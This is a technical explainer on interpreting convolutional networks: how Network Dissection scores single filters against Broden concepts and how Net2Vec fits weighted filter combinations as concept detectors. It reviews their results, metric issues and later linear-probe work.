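# Weighted combinations of convolutional filters as detectors of human concepts

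## Background: filters, concepts and how a match is scored

A convolutional neural network is a program that takes in an image and outputs a prediction, such as the name of the object in the picture. It computes the prediction through a long series of multiplications and additions, using numbers it learns in training. During training, the program works through a large collection of labelled images and gradually adjusts these numbers until its predictions mostly match the labels. Most early research on this topic used AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton published in 2012. Researchers trained copies of it on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, and on Places205, which has 2.4 million images in 205 scene classes.

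A network trained to name images comes with no description of what its intermediate values represent. One way to find out is to pick a human concept, such as "dog", "wood" or "red", and test whether some part of the network responds where the concept appears and nowhere else. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tested single filters, the learned pattern detectors that make up such a network. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) used a weighted sum of all the filters in a layer as the detector. The sums did better on average than single filters, but far better for some categories of concept than for others, and Fong and Vedaldi suggested that certain concepts fit the filters less well, whatever the weights. Whether that is right depends a good deal on how researchers define a concept and score a match.

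### Filters, activation maps and layers

An image enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A filter (called a "unit" or "channel" in many papers) is a small grid of learned weights. The network places the filter on a patch of the image, multiplies each number in the patch by the corresponding weight, and adds the products. The sum is the filter's response at that position.

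A 3 × 3 filter for grey images, where black is 0 and white is 1, might have weights of −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. Its response is 3 on a patch that is black on the left and white on the right, 0 on an evenly grey patch, and −3 on a patch that is white on the left and black on the right. So this filter detects vertical edges that go from dark to light, from left to right.

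The network then applies the ReLU ("rectified linear unit") function, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), to the sum. This leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In the example, the edge from light to dark now gets 0, the same as no edge. The network repeats the calculation at every position with the same weights. The resulting grid of responses is the filter's activation map, which shows roughly where in the image the pattern occurs.

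A layer is a set of filters that work on the same input. A layer with 96 filters produces 96 activation maps, and the next layer takes these maps as its input, with 96 numbers at each position instead of three. Its filters can therefore respond to arrangements of earlier patterns, such as edges that form a corner or, in later layers, corners and textures that form a wheel. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5.

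The grids get coarser with depth. A filter may move across its input in steps of several positions instead of one, and between some layers the network keeps only the largest response in each small block of neighbours (pooling). This reduces computation and does little harm to the network's own task, which is to name the image, not to outline things in it. The code that Bau and colleagues released feeds AlexNet images of 227 × 227 pixels. Fong and Vedaldi report in *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'* that only 13 × 13 positions remain by conv5. Each position corresponds to a square about 17 pixels wide, although its response depends on a larger area around that square. An object that fills 1% of the image covers fewer than two of the 169 positions.

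### Filter space

At any one position in conv5 the network produces 256 numbers, one from each filter. They can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with 256 axes. This is filter space, and every position of every image puts one point into it. A single-filter detector uses one coordinate of the point and ignores the other 255. A combined detector uses a weighted sum,

$$s = w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + \dots + w_K a_K,$$

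where $a_k$ is the response of filter $k$, $K$ is the number of filters in the layer, and the list of weights $w$ is the concept vector. The weights pick out a direction in filter space, and $s$ grows as the point lies further along it. As Fong and Vedaldi point out, a single filter is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. Its direction is one of the axes.

A weighted sum of two filters can pick out a concept that neither filter picks out alone. In a made-up example, filter 1 responds to fur and filter 2 to hanging, ear-like shapes. Their responses are (5, 0) to a rug, (4, 4) to a dog's head and (0, 5) to a drooping leaf. Filter 1 alone ranks the rug above the dog, and filter 2 alone ranks the leaf above the dog. With a weight of 1 on each filter, the sums are 5, 8 and 5, so only the dog exceeds a cutoff of 6.

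Some patterns cannot be matched by any weighted sum with a single cutoff. For example, a concept might be present at (5, 0) and (0, 5) but absent at (0, 0) and (5, 5). Any weights that put the first two points above the cutoff also put (5, 5) above it, unless the cutoff is negative, in which case (0, 0) is above it too.

Fong and Vedaldi argue that networks should use combinations of filters to represent concepts, because a layer has far fewer filters than there are concepts that a network may need for a complex scene. At least some concepts must therefore share filters. The two founding works used versions of AlexNet with different layer sizes. The version used by Bau and colleagues has 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters in its five convolutional layers, while Fong and Vedaldi's has 64, 192, 384, 256 and 256, so only conv3 and conv5 match in size.

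### Broden, the collection of labelled concepts

Scoring a filter against a concept requires images in which the concept's location is already known. Bau and colleagues built such a collection by merging five existing ones and named it Broden, for "broadly and densely labeled". Slides from their laboratory, MIT CSAIL (2017), list 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts. The concepts fall into six categories.

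| Category | Concepts | Source of the labels | What a label covers | Images per concept (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE | whole image | 38 |
| Object | 584 | ADE, Pascal-Context | pixels | 491 |
| Part | 234 | ADE, Pascal-Part | pixels | 854 |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | pixels | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | whole image | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | computed from the pixels | pixels | 59,250 |

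The six counts add up to 1,376, not 1,197. Some words probably belong to more than one category, since the code from Bau and colleagues picks a "primary" category for each label.

Every concept corresponds to an English word. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, dropped positional distinctions such as "left" and "top", and kept only labels with at least ten images. One pixel can carry several labels. For example, a pixel in the left front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

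A program, rather than people, labelled the colours in Broden. It gave each pixel the most probable of eleven names (black, blue, brown, grey, green, orange, pink, purple, red, white and yellow), using probabilities that van de Weijer and colleagues had worked out from Google Images. "Red" is therefore a range of pixel values, and a white wall in shadow may well be labelled grey even if a person in the room would call it white.

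Scene and texture labels have no outline. Every pixel in a photograph of a kitchen counts as "kitchen", even the pixels that show a cat. Fong and Vedaldi therefore left out both categories when they tested how well a detector outlines a concept, which reduced their list to 682 concepts. They could use 1,189 concepts for the easier task of telling whether a concept occurs anywhere in an image, leaving out only eight scenes for which they had no validation images.

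The number of examples varies greatly between concepts. On average, a colour appears in 94% of the collection, while a scene appears in only 38 images. Fitting 256 weights to a typical scene therefore means setting more weights than there are images of it, and the weights may suit those images but no others.

Broden's vocabulary also limits which filters can score well. As Bau and colleagues acknowledge, a filter that responds to something Broden doesn't label will score badly, however consistent its responses are.

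### Scoring one filter

Network Dissection treats each filter as if it outlined a concept, and measures how closely the outlines match the labels. It requires no training and does not change the network.

Bau and colleagues first run all the images through the network and collect each filter's responses at every position. From these they choose a threshold $T_k$ that filter $k$ exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. Each filter gets its own threshold because one filter's responses may be much higher than another's. On a 13 × 13 grid, Broden's images have about 10.7 million positions in total, and a filter exceeds its threshold at about 53,500 of them, or less than one per image on average.

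Next they enlarge the activation map to the size of the label map by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between known positions with values that change evenly from one position to the next. The pixels of the enlarged map at or above the threshold $T_k$ form the mask $M_k(x)$, the region that filter $k$ marks in image $x$.

The score compares this mask with $L_c(x)$, the region that carries the label of concept $c$:

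$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The vertical bars denote the number of pixels in a region. The numerator counts the pixels in both regions (the intersection), and the denominator counts those in at least one of them (the union). A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0. Both sums run over the images before the division, so the score treats all the images as one large picture. Fong and Vedaldi call it the set IoU.

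Take three small images of 100 pixels each, all with object labels, and the concept "dog":

- In the first image the dog covers 40 pixels. The filter marks 20, of which 15 lie on the dog. Intersection 15, union 45.
- In the second a small dog covers 10 pixels and the filter marks nothing. Intersection 0, union 10.
- The third has no dog, but the filter marks 5 pixels of a rug. Intersection 0, union 5.

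The set IoU is 15 / 60 = 0.25. Averaging the three separate scores would give 0.11, because the small dog would then count as much as the large one.

The score also depends on which images enter the sums. Bau and colleagues use every image with at least one label of the same category as the concept, so the rug lowers the filter's score. An image with only texture labels would not enter the sums for "dog". Fong and Vedaldi define the sums over only the images that contain the concept. Under that definition, the third image is excluded and the score rises to 15 / 55, or 0.27. Scores from the two works are therefore not strictly comparable, even where the measure has the same name.

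Bau and colleagues call a filter a detector for a concept if its score exceeds 0.04. If a filter passes for several concepts, they keep the one with the highest score. They rate a layer by the number of different concepts its filters detect. The cutoff is lenient, because if the mask and the labelled region are equal in size, a score of 0.04 means that only one thirteenth of each overlaps the other. Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. This supports using the cutoff to compare networks, but does little to justify calling a filter with a score of 0.05 a "dog filter".

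The filters that Bau and colleagues chose to show on their project page score higher, from 0.058 to 0.293. They are matched to house, dog, train, plant and airplane, and come from three networks newer than AlexNet. Even at the highest score, the filter and the labels overlap on less than a third of the pixels that either of them marks.

Bau and colleagues also had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, check the labels. The workers looked at 15 images per filter, with the regions of strongest response highlighted, and voted on whether a given phrase described most of them. Of the 256 filters in conv5, 194 had a meaning that people could agree on. For those filters, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written. In conv1 the figures were 37% and 82%, which Bau and colleagues attribute to Broden having few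 words for simple patterns. The agreement at conv5 is respectable, but it was measured only on the images with the strongest responses, where a filter's label fits best.

### Two separate questions

Fong and Vedaldi ask whether a filter encodes a concept "fully and exclusively". The set IoU combines these two criteria into one score. A mask that covers half of every dog and nothing else scores 0.5, and so does a mask that covers every dog completely plus an equal area of sofa. One of the showcase airplane filters, unit 759 in a layer of the network GoogLeNet, scores 0.144, well above the cutoff, but Bau and colleagues note that it responds to white ellipsoids as well as to jets. A detector's score can also come from a spurious cue, something that often accompanies the concept without being part of it, like the grass under a horse.

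A concept's axis alignment is the degree to which it lies along a single filter in filter space. The concept is linearly readable if it lies along some weighted sum of filters. It may also lie along neither a single filter nor a weighted sum, like the four-point pattern above. Network Dissection deliberately measures only axis alignment. Bau and colleagues expected that a concept would often match a combination of several filters, but they wanted to know how far a network separates concepts into single ones. A low score on their measure is therefore no evidence that the layer lacks the concept.

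A representation can be linearly readable without being axis-aligned. Suppose we rotate the axes of filter space but leave the points where they are. Each new axis is a weighted sum of the old filters, so any sum that worked before still works with suitably changed weights, and linear readability stays the same. Axis alignment, however, may disappear. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) rotated the axes to test whether typical directions in filter space match some concept, in which case single filters are nothing special, or whether training converges on axes that fit human concepts unusually well.

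Answering one question does not answer the other. Unit 759 lies on an axis by definition, yet it responds to both jets and ellipsoids. In the two-filter example, an equal-weight sum of the filters detects the dog's head without error, even though the head does not lie on any axis.

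## Fitting weights to labelled concepts: the Net2Vec experiments

To test whether concepts are linearly readable, Fong and Vedaldi fitted weights for nearly every concept in Broden. For more than half of these concepts, they fitted two sets, one to outline the concept in an image (segmentation) and one to tell whether the image contains it (classification). They worked mainly with AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They kept the network's own weights fixed and trained only the detectors on top of its layers.

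A weighted sum is a deliberately weak detector. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* that an image itself contains everything a person needs to find a dog in it. A powerful enough detector could therefore find dogs in the output of a layer that merely copied the image. If a weighted sum of the layer's filter outputs is enough to find them, the layer must already have done most of the processing needed to detect dogs.

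### Outlining a concept

The segmentation detector uses the thresholds from Network Dissection, where $T_k$ is the value that filter $k$ exceeds at 0.5% of positions. At each position, a filter counts as 1 if it exceeds its threshold (it "fires") and as 0 if it doesn't. The detector adds up the weights of the filters that fire:

$$M(x;w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

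$A_k(x)$ is the activation map of filter $k$ for image $x$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and a sum of 0 becomes 0.5. After bilinear enlargement to the size of the label map, pixels with a value above 0.5 form the mask.

This sum weights thresholded responses, so a filter contributes the same amount whether it barely passes its threshold or responds ten times as strongly. The weights therefore define a direction in a space of binary values, which is not quite filter space.

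The formula also has no bias, a constant that would allow the cutoff to be learned. Where no filter fires, the value is 0.5, whatever the weights. The Net2Vec code, which extends the code that Bau and colleagues released, keeps only values above 0.5 when it draws example masks, so a combined detector can mark a position only if at least one filter fires there. In conv5, an average of 1.28 of the 256 filters fire at each position. In conv1, which has 64 filters, at least one fires at no more than 32% of positions.

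Fong and Vedaldi fit the weights on one part of Broden and compute the set IoU on another, the validation images. Both parts include only images that contain the concept, so the detector for "dog" learns to separate dogs from the sofas and lawns in the same photographs.

The fit uses gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that lower a penalty, the loss. Fong and Vedaldi describe theirs as a cross entropy for each pixel, weighted by the concept's mean size. Cross entropy is the negative logarithm of the value that the detector gave to the correct answer, so confident mistakes cost the most. With $L_c = 1$ on the concept's pixels and 0 elsewhere, such a loss would be

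$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \big[\alpha L_c \log M + (1-\alpha)(1-L_c)\log(1-M)\big],$$

summed over all pixels of the $N$ images, where $1-\alpha$ is the average share of an image that the concept covers. If a concept covers 10%, each of its pixels has a weight of 0.9 and every other pixel a weight of 0.1. The two groups then matter equally in total, so an empty mask is no longer a cheap solution.

The formula in the published paper has no logarithms. With one misplaced bracket corrected, it is

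$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \big[\alpha M L_c + (1-\alpha)(1-M)(1-L_c)\big],$$

and the preprint by Fong and Vedaldi has the same formula. This is probably a slip. The text calls the loss a cross entropy, and so does Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, who rebuilt the method. The classification loss in the supplement by Fong and Vedaldi does have logarithms, though it lacks the minus sign, and anyone who minimised it as printed would get a detector that is as wrong as possible.

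If the training did follow the printed formula, the weights could be much worse than necessary. Suppose the detector gives a value of 0.01 to a pixel that belongs to the concept. With logarithms, the slope of the loss with respect to the weighted sum is 0.99α in size. Without them, it is 0.0099α, a hundredth of that, so gradient descent hardly corrects the mistake.

### Three filters and eight positions

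Suppose an image has eight positions and the concept fills positions 1 to 4. Filter A fires at 1 and 2, filter B at 3, 4 and 5, and filter C at 5 and 6. A and B each have a weight of 1, and C has a weight of −2.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
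| Filter C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A + B − 2C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| After the sigmoid | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Filter A alone covers two of the concept's four positions and nothing else, so its IoU is 2/4 = 0.5. Filter B covers two of them plus position 5, which is outside the concept, so its IoU is 2/5 = 0.4. Filter C scores 0. The combination scores 1, compared with 0.5 for the best single filter.

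Filter C never fires on the concept, but it makes the mask perfect by keeping position 5 out. Without C, the sum of A and B would include that position and score 4/5 = 0.8. The perfect score also depends on excluding values of exactly 0.5. If they counted, the mask would include positions 7 and 8 and the score would fall to 4/6 = 0.67.

### Telling whether a concept is in the image

For classification, Fong and Vedaldi drop the thresholds. They average each filter's responses over the whole activation map, which has $H \times W$ positions, and add a bias $b$:

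$$f(x;w,b) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k w_k \cdot \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} A_{ijk}(x)\Big)$$

The result is an estimated probability that the concept occurs somewhere in the image. Most concepts are absent from most images, so training samples images with and without the concept equally often. The validation set is also balanced, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

| | Segmentation | Classification |
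|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 682 | 1,189 |
| Input from each filter | 1 or 0 at each position | average response over the image |
| Bias | no | yes |
| Training images | only those with the concept | with and without it, equally often |
| Size of the training steps (learning rate) | 0.0001 | 0.1, then 0.01 for the second half |
| Score | set IoU | accuracy |
| Best single filter | highest set IoU on the training images | largest weight, then refitted alone |

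To find out how many filters a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi first fitted weights to all the filters in a layer. They then kept only the $F$ filters with the largest absolute weights and fitted new weights to those, because the original weights had been fitted in combination with the filters now removed. For classification they tried 16 values of $F$ from 1 to 128 in the last three convolutional layers, and for segmentation 11 values from 1 to 224 in conv5.

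A large weight doesn't guarantee that a filter is useful by itself. In the three-filter example, C has the largest weight. With $F = 1$, the method would keep C, which scores 0, and discard A, which scores 0.5. With $F = 2$, it would keep C and one of the others and score 0.5 at best, although A and B together score 0.8.

Fong and Vedaldi confirm in their supplement that, in a few cases, the filter with the largest weight does not have the highest set IoU. This does not affect the segmentation results, because there they pick the best filter by its score. But for classification they pick it by its weight, which may make single filters look worse than they are. In conv1, the chosen filter classifies "cat", "chair", "dog", "horse", "cow" and "train" with accuracies between 44% and 49%, slightly worse than guessing.

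### How much the combinations gain

On average, the combined detectors beat the single-filter detectors on both tasks and in every layer. Fong and Vedaldi also report the share of concepts for which the combination does at least as well as the best filter on the validation images:

| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
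| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Net2Vec reports that the best single filter outperforms the weighted combination for "around 10%" of concepts. That is about right for classification, but for segmentation in conv5 the figure is 24.3%. Ties count in favour of the combination, including any in which both detectors score zero.

A single filter is a special case of a weighted combination, so a combination with ideal weights should do at least as well on the training images. When a single filter does better on new images, the weights may have overfit the training images, the fit may have stopped at poor weights, or weights that lower the loss may not raise the set IoU. Fong and Vedaldi trace most of these cases to concepts that are rare or very small. The percentages in the table are therefore better read as a lower limit on what weighted sums can do than as a measure of how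 many concepts are linearly readable.

The gains vary a lot in size. Even for colours, combinations improve on single filters by up to four times, and the improvement starts in conv1. But the single-filter scores are low. Among the conv1 filters that Fong and Vedaldi list in the supplement, the highest scores are 0.098 for "red", 0.035 for "green" and 0.025 for "yellow", so even a fourfold gain would raise the score for "red" to only 0.39.

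Across all concepts, the largest gains are about 0.4 in set IoU and 0.5 in accuracy. The accuracy figure may be unreliable because many scenes have very few images. In conv5, the single-filter detector reaches 100% for "golf course" and 0% for "indoor badminton court". Because the set is balanced, the 0% score is more likely to come from a tiny validation set than from anything in the network.

Fong and Vedaldi repeated the comparison on other networks. The supervised ones, which learned from human labels, were AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, each trained on ImageNet and on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. Five others were self-supervised versions of AlexNet, which learned without human labels, for example by tracking objects in video or by predicting the sound that goes with a picture. Combinations scored 2 to 4 times as high as the best single filter in the supervised networks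 and 5 to 6 times as high in the self-supervised ones.

Fong and Vedaldi conclude that self-supervised networks spread Broden's concepts over more filters. This is plausible, since self-supervised training doesn't reward a filter for matching a word. But a ratio is also large when its denominator is small, so a sixfold gain doesn't mean that the combined detector is better than its counterpart in a supervised network.

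In the supplement, Fong and Vedaldi report that average classification accuracy stops improving beyond about 40 to 50 filters in each of the last three convolutional layers, though the number differs by category and task. Accuracy drops in AlexNet's fully connected layers, which follow conv5 and have no grid of positions. Fong and Vedaldi suspect that the 4,096 units in each of these layers are more distributed and harder to fit weights to.

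### Filters that serve several concepts

To see how much concepts share filters, Fong and Vedaldi counted how many concepts each filter is best for. About 15% of the filters in conv1 are the best for at least 20 concepts in segmentation and at least 30 in classification. Many filters in the other layers are not the best for any concept.

These counts are weak evidence. Conv1 has 64 filters for 682 concepts, so even an equal distribution would give each filter more than ten. The best filter for a concept can also be very bad, because some filter has to come first even when none detects the concept. Filter 19 in conv1 is the best for 25 concepts, from "aquarium" (0.246) through "water" (0.019) to "wave" (0.0000).

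A filter that never comes first can still be useful. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that such filters probably don't detect highly discriminative features, but the perfect mask in the example needs both filters B and C, which never come first.

The supplement has a shorter, more convincing list of 13 conv5 filters that each score above 0.15 for several concepts, on both the training and the validation images. Filter 66 scores 0.213 for "sheep", 0.209 for "horse" and 0.197 for "cow". Judging by the images, Fong and Vedaldi think it responds to the torso of a pastoral animal, a concept that Broden does not label.

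The other filters on the list share concepts for different reasons. Filter 111 detects "screen", "monitor", "tvmonitor" and "silver screen", and filter 206 detects "aqueduct" and "viaduct". These overlaps come largely from near-synonyms in Broden's vocabulary, and both filters would look more exclusive if it had fewer of them. Filter 32, however, scores 0.309 for "swimming pool", 0.263 for "aquarium" and 0.257 for "pool table", which have little in common except, presumably, a large area of blue or green.

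Several filters can also detect the same concept. Filters 109, 130 and 176 all score above 0.15 for both "dog" and "cat". Someone who selected only the best "dog" filter would miss the other two and overlook how much the two concepts overlap in this layer.

### Images that the best filter misses

The set IoU pools all images into one score, which hides how a detector does on each image, so Fong and Vedaldi also computed the IoU for each one. For many images of dogs and trains, the best single filter scores exactly zero, often because its activation doesn't exceed the strict threshold anywhere in the image.

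An image in which the filter misses a dog lowers the set IoU, because the dog's pixels still count towards the union. Fong and Vedaldi write that the set IoU doesn't consider such images, but their own formula includes them. Because the score pools all images, it can't show whether a filter outlines every dog poorly or outlines some dogs well and misses the rest.

To show typical results, Net2Vec ranked the images with a score above zero for each detector and picked one at every tenth of the ranking. For "dog" and "airplane", the combined detector's masks are informative for most of these images, even near the bottom, while the single filter's masks make sense only towards the top.

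The usual practice of showing the images that activate a filter most strongly can mislead in either direction, as the concept "train" illustrates. In the supplement, Fong and Vedaldi report that filter 96 in conv5 is the best one for "train", yet the first picture of a train ranks only 27th among the images that activate it most. The images that best match the combined weights are mostly sensible, though they include some buses and a washing machine that look a bit like trains.

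### Weights compared with single-filter scores

Filters that detect a concept well on their own also tend to have larger weights in the combination. For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi correlated the filters' set IoU scores with their weights, after setting negative weights to zero. The correlation was statistically significant (p < 0.01) for 47.33% of concepts in conv1, 69.12% in conv2, 81.14% in conv3, 79.13% in conv4 and 82.47% in conv5.

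Even a fairly weak correlation can be significant here, and the threshold falls as the number of filters in a layer grows. In a standard two-sided test, a correlation of about 0.32 is significant with the 64 filters of conv1, while 0.16 is enough with the 256 filters of conv5. Some of the rise from 47% to 82% may therefore come from the larger number of filters and not from a closer match.

Setting negative weights to zero also removes part of what makes a combination work. Filter C in the example would get a weight of zero, the same as a filter the detector ignores, even though C is the filter that clears position 5.

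Fong and Vedaldi propose measuring how much a filter contributes to encoding the concept by its share of the total absolute weight, $|w_k| / \sum_j |w_j|$. In the example, this gives 25% each for A and B and 50% for C. These shares describe the detector, but they don't show whether the network itself uses any of these filters to recognise the concept.

### Concept vectors as embeddings

A list of weights is also a point in a space, and concepts with similar weights lie in similar directions. Fong and Vedaldi treat the concept vectors as embeddings, a term from language processing for lists of numbers that place related words near each other. They measure closeness by cosine similarity,

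$$\cos(w, v) = \frac{w \cdot v}{\|w\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. The length of the vectors plays no role. This is sensible for segmentation, since doubling all the weights would give exactly the same mask.

The nearest neighbours of "dog" in conv5 depend on the task:

| Rank | Segmentation | Classification |
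|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat (0.81) | muzzle (0.73) |
| 2 | horse (0.73) | paw (0.65) |
| 3 | muzzle (0.73) | tail (0.52) |
| 4 | ear (0.72) | nose (0.47) |
| 5 | tail (0.72) | torso (0.44) |

Fong and Vedaldi describe the neighbours in segmentation as objects of a similar kind and those in classification as parts of the object. The contrast is only partial, because three of the five neighbours in segmentation are also parts. "Muzzle" is as close as "horse", and "ear" and "tail" trail them by only 0.01. But the classification list includes no animals other than dogs. "Wheel" follows a similar pattern, with "bicycle" (0.86) as its nearest neighbour in segmentation and "headlight" (0.66) in classification.

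The way each detector learns probably explains most of this. A detector that outlines dogs needs filters that fire on the animal and not on the lawn around it, and many of those filters work equally well for cats or horses. A detector that decides whether a photograph contains a dog can use anything that distinguishes such photographs from all others. Photographs with a labelled muzzle are largely photographs of dogs, so the "muzzle" and "dog" classifiers are trained on many of the same positive examples. The results for scenes, which have only classification vectors, also fit this explanation, since the nearest neighbours of "bedroom" are "headboard" (0.90) and "bed" (0.85).

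The two "dog" vectors come from the same layer of the same network, but they have different neighbours because they were fitted to different tasks. One separates dog pixels from other pixels in photographs of dogs, and the other separates photographs of dogs from other photographs. Neither is therefore the single concept of a dog in conv5, and a statement such as "the network represents dogs as similar to cats" is incomplete unless it specifies the task.

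Fong and Vedaldi also clustered the vectors, and some clusters grouped related concepts. The segmentation vector for "dog" was grouped with those for "cat", "horse", "sheep", "cow", "elephant", "ear", "neck", "tail", "muzzle" and "fur". Its classification vector was grouped with those for "cat" and ten body parts. Not every cluster is so meaningful. One of the 50 segmentation clusters has more than a hundred members, including "black", "knife", "aircraft carrier" and "bathrobe".

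Fong and Vedaldi also add and subtract concept vectors, as researchers had done with word vectors. The nearest concept to grass + blue − green is "sky", with a cosine similarity of only 0.17. Random directions in 256 dimensions have cosine similarities centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1/16, or about 0.06, so the best match among 682 random candidates would typically reach about 0.2. The only evidence from this sum is therefore that the nearest concept happens to be "sky", and they print just four such sums. Only one of the four, tree − wood, clearly exceeds the level of chance, with a similarity of 0.36 to "plant".

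The similarities between individual concepts are much higher and better supported. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) credits work of this kind with the first evidence that linear concept vectors behave like word vectors. Schwalbe later found that body parts are arranged sensibly in AlexNet, VGG16 and the object detector Mask R-CNN, with "hand" near "arm", "foot" near "leg", and "eye" farthest from the rest.

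Vectors from different networks can't be compared weight by weight, because filter 66 in one network is unrelated to filter 66 in another. Fong and Vedaldi instead compute the similarity of every pair of concepts within each network and compare the resulting tables. They also include two tables based on language, one from the dictionary-like hierarchy WordNet and one from Word2Vec, which they trained on Wikipedia text. Over the 501 concepts shared by all the tables, those built from classification vectors are closer to both language tables than those built from segmentation vectors. This makes sense for Word2Vec, since it learns from which words appear together and classification learns from what appears together in photographs.

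### What later work kept and changed

Later work has kept the weighted sum almost unchanged but has changed the details of the fit much more. Schwalbe and colleagues describe the detector as a 1 × 1 convolution, a new filter that combines the outputs of all the layer's filters at one position at a time.

Schwalbe dropped the thresholds, because computing them requires keeping the responses to the entire dataset in memory. Test scores stayed the same, which suggests that using actual responses instead of yes-or-no answers makes little difference, at least for the five body parts in that study. She also added a bias, raised the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.001, cut the number of images per step from 64 to 8, and used Adam, a more adaptive form of gradient descent. She replaced the cross entropy with a Dice loss, which directly rewards overlap between mask and label.

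These changes considerably improved the scores for body parts. With the original settings, average scores for parts were below 0.05, which a mask covering the whole image can also reach. Some of the low scores from 2018 were therefore due to how the weights were fitted rather than to the network.

Schwalbe and colleagues also used no thresholds, but they returned to the weighted cross entropy, which they consider more stable than a loss based on overlap. They resized both the activation maps and the labels to 80 × 80 pixels to save computation. They applied the method to seven networks, including transformers, which split an image into patches and exchange information between them. They found that the detectors often rely on the background.

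Kim and colleagues (2018) began a second line of work at the same time. According to *FastCAV* (2025), they fitted a linear classifier to separate images of a user-chosen concept from random images, using a layer's activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. It serves the same purpose as the classification vector in Net2Vec, but Kim and colleagues didn't average over positions, so a CAV for conv5 would have one weight for each filter at each of the 169 positions, or 43,264 weights instead of 256.

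Linear detectors are still used on newer networks. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) uses them to detect concepts in transformers for images and text. It fits them with cross entropy, balanced examples and no bias, which combines features of both detectors from 2018. It also tests a simpler vector, the average of all positive examples, which doesn't use negative ones.

Fong and Vedaldi wanted the vectors to reveal the role of individual filters and the relations between concepts. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) treats Net2Vec somewhat more narrowly, as a way to compare whole feature spaces and not as a tool for analysing single components.

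Mikriukov and colleagues changed the method more fundamentally in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023), fitting a separate vector to each image of a concept. Each vector separates, for example, one dog from the background of one photograph. According to Schwalbe and colleagues, the average of these vectors is similar but generally not equal to the Net2Vec vector for the same images. Mikriukov and colleagues use Net2Vec as a baseline, both with all filters and with only 16.

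## Which kinds of concept fit the filters poorly, and in which layers

In Net2Vec, Fong and Vedaldi found that scores for AlexNet trained on ImageNet generally rise with depth on both tasks, with colours as the notable exception. Average classification accuracy also varies considerably between categories, in much the same way for single filters as for combinations. From this they infer that certain concepts are "less well-aligned via linear combination to the filter space".

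Other explanations fit the same evidence. A weighted sum might fail on "leather" because the layer has lost the information needed to detect it, because the layer has the information but no weighted sum can extract it, or because the labels are poor or the images too few. Poor labels and small samples would lower the scores of single filters and combinations alike, which is the pattern Fong and Vedaldi observed. Testing a more flexible detector on the same filters would help to distinguish these explanations. If it detected leather much better in new images, the layer must contain information that the weighted sum failed to use. Fong and Vedaldi recommend non-linear methods for future work but didn't test any.

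### Colours early, objects late

Colours are probably an exception because Broden's colour labels depend only on the pixel values that conv1 receives, so later layers can't add any information about them. Each position in a later layer also depends on a larger area of the image, which mixes a pixel's colour with the colours around it. For objects, no weighted sum of edges and colour patches separates dogs from rugs at all well, so the earlier layers first have to combine these into larger patterns.

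Materials fit the conv1 filters even worse than colours do. Among the conv1 filters listed in Fong and Vedaldi's supplement, the highest scores are 0.067 for "orange" and 0.038 for "pink", but only 0.0095 for "wood", 0.0092 for "fabric", 0.0036 for "leather" and 0.0009 for "concrete". This makes sense, since a wooden floor and a wooden chair may share neither colour nor outline.

Deeper layers don't always outline concepts better. In GoogLeNet, two layers with 14 × 14 positions do so better than the later layers with 7 × 7 positions. Fong and Vedaldi attribute this to the later layers' coarser grid, so comparing layers partly means comparing resolutions.

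Fong and Vedaldi left textures out of their main segmentation results, but their supplement gives set IoU scores for some of them. Textures have the highest scores on the supplement's list of conv5 filters that detect several concepts. Filter 15 scores 0.47 for "polka-dotted", 0.42 for "honeycombed" and 0.37 for "dotted", while the best score for "dog" on that list is 0.19.

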